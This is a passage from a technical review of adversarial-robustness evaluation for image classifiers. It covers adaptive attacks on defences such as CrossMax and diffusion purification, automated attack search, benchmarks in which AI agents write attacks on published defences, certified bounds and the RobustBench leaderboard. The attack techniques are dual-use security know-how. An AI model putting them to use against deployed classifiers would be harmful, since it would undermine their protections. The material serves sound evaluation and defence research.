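| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
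| + transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more computation and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even plain PGD was stronger than AutoAttack, probably because 500 steps let it average out some of the noise. The transfer attack used images made against a simplified version of the defence, with a plain average in place of CrossMax. This version was much easier to break, which may mean either that CrossMax provides real robustness or that it only hides the errors. The same images also fooled the full defence, which supports the second explanation.

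The last stage of the PGD attack used up to 400 steps and averaged up to 100 gradients at each, for a maximum of 40,000 gradients per image. Averaging more than 100 gradients brought no consistent improvement. The adapted APGD attack also used transfer and EoT, and it started with a limit of 3ε, then reduced it to 2ε and then ε. This let it find a promising direction before it had to meet the real limit. On its own, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%.

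All of these techniques already existed when Fort and Lakshminarayanan published the defence, and so did a test that could have exposed the weak evaluation. Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed it as a unit test, a software engineering term for a check on one part of a program. The evaluator keeps the trained network but replaces its final layer with a two-class layer, trained so that every test image has an adversarial example within the allowed limit. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this modified model. If the attack fails to find an adversarial example for an image, the attack is inadequate, because one always exists.

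The original attack found the artificial errors on only 60% of images, which was enough to reject the evaluation but not to estimate the defence's true accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack had lowered accuracy by 27 points. If it had also found 60% of the real errors, finding all of them would have lowered accuracy by about 45 points, to 44%. The adaptive attack lowered it to 11%, so the real errors were evidently harder for AutoAttack to find than the artificial ones.

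The attackers also made a serious mistake in their first report, which contained changes ten times larger than the limit. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. After k stages, a pixel's value could have changed by up to k × 8/255. Fort found the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack.

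With such a bug, an attack that breaks the rules can push the measured accuracy below the model's true robust accuracy, so the result is no longer an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program that loads the original images and the unmodified defence. Any evaluator can do the same with little extra work.

### Purification defences

Many recent defences clean an image before classifying it, a method called purification. PixelDefend, which Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, was an early example. Newer versions often use a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into realistic images. The defence adds noise to the input to obscure the attacker's changes, then uses the model to restore a clean image.

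This design combines most of the difficulties described so far. The restoration is usually random, and it takes many steps, so exact gradients require a lot of computation. An evaluator who approximates the gradient badly or tries too few random draws will overestimate the defence's robustness.

According to Talluri's 2026 review, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of diffusion purification had computed gradients incorrectly and sampled the defence's randomness improperly. When they corrected both mistakes in their 2025 tests, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that classify several purified copies and take a majority vote. Talluri recommends at least 50 random draws in future evaluations.

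*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same problem can continue after a defence has been broken. Lee and Kim broke an influential diffusion defence by Nie and colleagues and proposed an improved version. But they tested it only with the attack that had broken the original, and didn't design a new attack for it.

Räber and colleagues studied purification by image compression, which discards fine detail and may discard the attack with it. They tested several compression models in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The two strongest attacks were PGD with the compressor's own gradients and BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compressor. They also tried BPDA with the identity function, and an adaptive attack that ignored the classifier and was designed to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible.

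Conventional compression gave little protection. At ε = 8/255, a ResNet-50 kept 0.24% accuracy with JPEG. Compressors trained to produce realistic images did better. With one of these, CRDR, accuracy was 8.6% at the low realism setting and 21.18% at the high one. A realistic compressor replaces lost detail with plausible detail, such as new leaf texture on a tree, and Räber and colleagues think this covers up the attack. They argue that masked gradients do not explain the difference.

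The ranking of the compressors is probably more reliable than the exact figures. Räber and colleagues used ten PGD iterations by default, whereas the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" used hundreds. They present the result as a challenge for future attackers and don't claim to have found a secure defence. Even at the smaller limit of 4/255, the best compressor kept only 39% accuracy.

### How far adaptation can be automated

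Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs careful individual treatment. But they broke all thirteen defences they studied with techniques that were already well known. If those techniques are reusable, a program might be able to find the right combination for each defence.

Yao and colleagues wrote such a program, Adaptive AutoAttack. It chooses from eight basic attacks, several losses and a range of settings, and it can apply EoT. It can also remove a layer from the network or replace its gradient with BPDA. The search has three stages:

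1. Try each possible removal and replacement with a quick APGD attack, and keep the version of the network that is easiest to break.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and repeat until one attack is left.
3. Remove the images that this attack breaks and search again for an attack on the rest. The standard search ends after three attacks.

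The program makes all its adversarial examples on the simplified network but counts only those that also fool the original defence, so the simplification can't exaggerate the attack's success.

Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences, adding BPDA to AutoAttack where a defence had no usable gradient. On ten of them, the attacks the program discovered found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images. On the other 14, they were about as strong as AutoAttack and typically ran about twice as fast.

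The largest gains required more computation than the standard search. On one defence with masked gradients, the standard search lowered accuracy only from 64.91% to 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per image for each attack, accuracy fell to 17.70%. That search took almost 26 hours and the final attack another 38, whereas AutoAttack had finished in under three hours. Three of the other large gains were on defences that Yao and colleagues had built from existing parts. On five leading adversarially trained models, the search gained at most 0.08 percentage points.

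Experts had already written attacks for three of the defences, which allows a direct comparison:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automatic search | Attack written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54%, or 26.87% with eight attacks | 31.6% |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |

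For k-winners-take-all, Yao and colleagues removed the technique known to work, to see whether the program could find another. Against the detector by Hu and colleagues, the program chose a relatively weak form of PGD. A stronger attack would have made the network too confident in the wrong class, which the detector could detect. An expert might not think to try a weaker attack, but the program doesn't start with a preference for stronger ones.

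The search can only combine techniques that someone has already added. An AI agent can read an unfamiliar defence, write new code and change its plan when an attack fails. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on attacking defences. It contains 51 implementations of published image-classifier defences, mostly in messy research code, and 24 simplified defences from an online course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual limits. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its original value, which is much easier than finding the true robust accuracy.

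General coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code in their first report, the number of defences that survived each step was:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its scores | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step gradient attack | 13 |
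| Extend it to a multi-step attack that succeeds | 11 |

Most failures happened before the attack itself, often because the agent couldn't turn complicated preprocessing code into a form that accepts an image and returns scores. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Other attempts failed for the same reasons that mislead human evaluators. In one case, the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which is valid to compute but unrelated to the classifier's errors.

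*AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, reports higher scores in the version presented at a conference in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the simplified ones. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had broken 75% of the simplified defences, almost as many as Opus 4, but only 13% of the research ones, so success on simplified defences is a poor guide to success on real research code.

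These scores are for models from 2025. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so current ones would probably break considerably more of the defences. Some of the defences have published attacks that a model may have seen in training. That mattered little for the early agents, which gained almost nothing even when Carlini and colleagues gave them the relevant attack paper, but a more capable agent could make better use of a published attack.

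In a neighbouring field, *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that found new white-box attacks on language models by repeatedly proposing, implementing and testing algorithms. These outperformed more than 30 existing methods, including versions with automatically tuned settings. The paper recommends this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Croce and Hein had proposed a fixed ensemble as that minimum six years earlier.

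## Reporting the result: sampling error, certified bounds and the RobustBench leaderboard

Most readers see the result as a single percentage, whichever attacks the evaluator runs. To judge it, they need to know how the evaluator produced it and how far it may be from the true robust accuracy.

### What a report should contain

The table combines the main items from a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 with some that are specific to AutoAttack.

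| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The threat model, including ε | Results for different limits are not comparable |
| The number of images and how the evaluator chose them | They determine the sampling error |
| Accuracy without an attack | A defence can lose so much ordinary accuracy that nobody would use it |
| Accuracy under each attack and under all of them together | Large disagreements suggest that some attacks failed |
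| The version of AutoAttack and any changed settings | The versions run different attacks |
| Any warnings from the code | The standard result may be too high |
| The adaptive attacks tried, including those that failed | Standard attacks are weak evidence for an unusual defence |
| The code and the weights of the tested model | Other people can attack the same model |

A defence that rejects suspicious inputs needs one more result, the share of ordinary images that it rejects at each setting of its threshold.

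Carlini and colleagues stress that the released weights should be those of the model in the paper, because results for any other version may not be comparable. Releasing the code is just as important, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the defences from the 2018 ICLR conference than testing their security. Croce and colleagues found that even the version of the PyTorch library made a small difference, changing the same ImageNet model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points.

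Carlini and colleagues warn that even a useless defence could satisfy their whole checklist, so a complete report can still be wrong. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the strongest defences at the time, yet it did not satisfy every item.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a model might face, so another sample would give a slightly different robust accuracy. If the accuracy is p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

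margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √0.00025, or 3.1 percentage points. With 10,000 images, the margin falls only by a factor of √10, to about one point.

| Images | Margin at 50% robust accuracy | Margin at 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±8.6 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±3.8 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.7 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±1.2 |
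| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.9 |

The margin covers only the choice of images, not the errors that a weak attack missed.

AutoAttack also makes random choices, but these barely change the result on a deterministic model. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy never exceeded 0.018 percentage points, or about two images in 10,000.

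Sampling error is large compared with the gaps between published models. The top 50 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard span 16.6 points of robust accuracy, so neighbouring entries are about a third of a point apart on average. The top two have robust accuracies of 73.71% and 73.10%. If they had been tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the margin of error on the difference would be ±1.2 points, twice the gap.

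In fact, both models faced the same images, which usually narrows the error. An image that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference. Suppose that only model A survives the attack on a images, and only model B on b images. When the gap is small, the margin on the difference is about

1.96 × √(a + b) / n

The leader survived on 61 more images than the runner-up, a lead of 0.61 points. If the two models disagreed on 401 images, with the leader surviving on 231 and the runner-up on the other 170, the margin of error would be ±0.4 points, and chance would not easily explain the lead. If they disagreed on 2,001 images, split 1,031 to 970, the margin of error would be ±0.9 points, and the lead could be due to chance. The runner-up is a modified copy of the leader, so they probably disagree on relatively few images. An evaluator would need the result for each image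 to check this, which is a good reason to publish those results.

A claim about a training method also has to allow for variation between training runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a fast form of adversarial training, 0.46 points above the best published fast method. The result is an average over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points. A lucky run is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement, which is plausible but not certain. All four runs used the same test images, so their spread doesn't include sampling error. The comparison also relies on published results for the older method instead of new runs, which would have allowed a comparison image by image.

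### Closing the gap from below

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound by proving for particular images that no allowed change can cause an error.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines two ways of calculating such a proof. The simpler one, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer could have. It then uses each layer's ranges to calculate the next layer's, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible margin against every wrong class is above zero, the image is certified.

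Interval bounds are often too wide because they ignore how units depend on one another. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units both equal x, and the margin is 0.5 plus the first unit minus the second. The units cancel, so the margin is always 0.5. But interval bounds allow the first unit to be 0 while the second is 1, which gives a lowest margin of −0.5. The proof then fails, even though the model classifies every x in the range correctly.

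The other method, CROWN, bounds each unit between straight-line functions of its inputs. In this example it uses the fact that both units equal x, so they cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5. It needs far more computation, so Zhang and colleagues used intervals for the inner layers and straight-line bounds only for the final calculation. They also trained the network to do well on the resulting worst case, which makes it easier to certify.

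For their MNIST model at ε = 0.3, the proved robust accuracy is 93.32%, and Croce and Hein measured 93.96%. The difference is only 64 of the 10,000 test images, for which there is neither a proof nor an adversarial example. No future attack within that ε can lower the measured figure by more than 0.64 points. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, such a proof covers only the images tested. For new digits from the same source, the proved figure still has a sampling margin of about half a point.

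The two bounds also provide a check on the software. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that AutoAttack accuracy cannot be below certified accuracy. If the measured value is lower, either the proof contains a mistake or the attack has exceeded its perturbation limit.

### Why few large models have a useful certificate

Calculating exactly how far a network's scores can move is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Faster methods use looser bounds, which tend to get looser still with each layer and with a larger ε. Zhang and colleagues took a small MNIST network that had been trained with interval bounds and certified it with three methods. The certified accuracies were 94%, 93% and 91% at ε = 0.1, and 89%, 35% and 2% at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds did best because training had fitted the network to them.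 A low certified accuracy may therefore mean only that the proof method doesn't suit the network.

Training for a certificate also costs ordinary accuracy. These are the best certified results on CIFAR-10 from Zhang and colleagues:

| ε | Accuracy without an attack | Proved robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 71.5% | 54.0% |
| 8/255 | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| 16/255 | 33.9% | 23.2% |

RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% proved robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so we know it to within 0.4 percentage points, but the network ranks 92nd of 99 on the leaderboard.

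Progress since then has mostly come from networks designed to be certified. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still uses seven-layer networks, and its limit on reduced ImageNet images is only 1/255. *LipNeXt* (2026) certifies models with a billion parameters against small l2 changes by limiting how fast their outputs can change. In its main CIFAR-10 comparison, the best proved accuracy at an l2 limit of 108/255, or 0.42, was 49.0%. Croce and colleagues measured 78.80% under AutoAttack for another network at a larger limit of 0.5. The 30-point gap may include real robustness that nobody can yet prove and errors that AutoAttack missed.

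### How RobustBench works

Most comparisons therefore rely on attacks, and these comparisons are fair only if everyone runs the same attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench's organisers test each submitted model themselves, using AutoAttack. They limit l∞ perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 4/255 for ImageNet, where they use a fixed sample of 5,000 images. A new entry needs a public paper and the model's weights. If the weights are missing, they may temporarily list the developer's own AutoAttack result and mark it as unverified.

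Croce and colleagues exclude from the leaderboard models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random outputs and models that run an optimisation while classifying an image, because no standard attack tests them all reliably. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees. They accept that the rules could discourage research on the excluded designs, but consider this better than a ranking full of inflated results.

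Each RobustBench entry shows the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which is the lowest result from any valid attack. Models are ranked by best known accuracy. RobustBench accepts stronger attacks from anyone, partly to stop developers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack. Another column marks results as potentially unreliable, for instance when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The k-winners-take-all network has this mark, and its best known accuracy is 7.40%.

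### The current leaders

In late 2026, these were the top five CIFAR-10 entries under l∞:

| Rank | Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
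| 5 | Wang and colleagues (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

All five used adversarial training with tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. An ordinary network at the bottom of the leaderboard has 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one. The first figure is only a rough guide to how much ordinary accuracy the leading models lose, because the ordinary network has a different architecture. *VanillaBench* was created to supply the missing comparisons.

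*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, still lists a 2024 result by Bartoldson and colleagues as the best on CIFAR-10. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that their approach would level off at about 90% robust accuracy, and that reaching this would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

The second row shows why the best known accuracy matters. MeanSparse adds an operation that simplifies the network's internal features. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 1.57 points higher than the original network's, which would have put MeanSparse first. APGD with a smooth substitute for the new operation's gradient (BPDA) then lowered its accuracy below the original's. The same thing happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, behind a model with 42.66%. None of these results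 has the "potentially unreliable" mark, so the mark can miss an overestimate large enough to change the leader.

Such large corrections are rare. On CIFAR-10, 16 of the 99 entries have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack result, and the difference is more than half a point for only four of them. But for the other 83, the two figures may match only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack. An evaluator should be more cautious about a model with an unusual component than about one that differs only in its training.

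### Is the benchmark a good guide to practice?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that it is not. They say that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because a simple detector can recognise them. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, attacked it, and converted each image into its spatial frequencies, which separate fine patterns from broad ones. They then trained a random forest to tell attacked images from clean ones. They also built a version of this detector that used the network's internal features instead of the image.

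| Attack | Success without a detector | Success without being detected, image version | Success without being detected, feature version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack | 100% | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% | 47.0% |

Lorenz and colleagues also found that gradient attacks such as AutoAttack became easier to detect as images got larger, and concluded that CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to realistic images.

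The experiment shows that AutoAttack is easy to detect when it isn't modified to evade detection. This is unsurprising because its first attack, APGD, tends to use the whole allowance even when a much smaller change would do. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack search for small changes, and tiny ones are enough to fool an undefended network. These attacks would need larger changes on a robust network, so they might lose some of their advantage in avoiding detection, but Lorenz and colleagues did not test a robust network.

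More seriously, none of the attacks took the detector into account. Carlini and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that there is no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence. Here an attacker wouldn't even need a new method, because the detector missed about half of DeepFool's attempts. The results are therefore better evidence against the detector than against the benchmark. RobustBench also measures whether any allowed change alters the model's answer, so a change that does so counts even if it is easy to detect.

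The broader objection, that the benchmark's threat model doesn't represent real-world attacks well, is much stronger. Croce and colleagues themselves write that a good result doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They consider small pixel changes realistic where an attacker can submit a digital file directly, but say that physical attacks are usually quite different.

Natural changes to an image can reverse the ranking. In an example from the software guide by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in heavy artificial fog, while the adversarially trained network of Carmon and colleagues correctly classified 31.1%. Adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's image corruptions, but a developer who expects fog would have to test for it separately.
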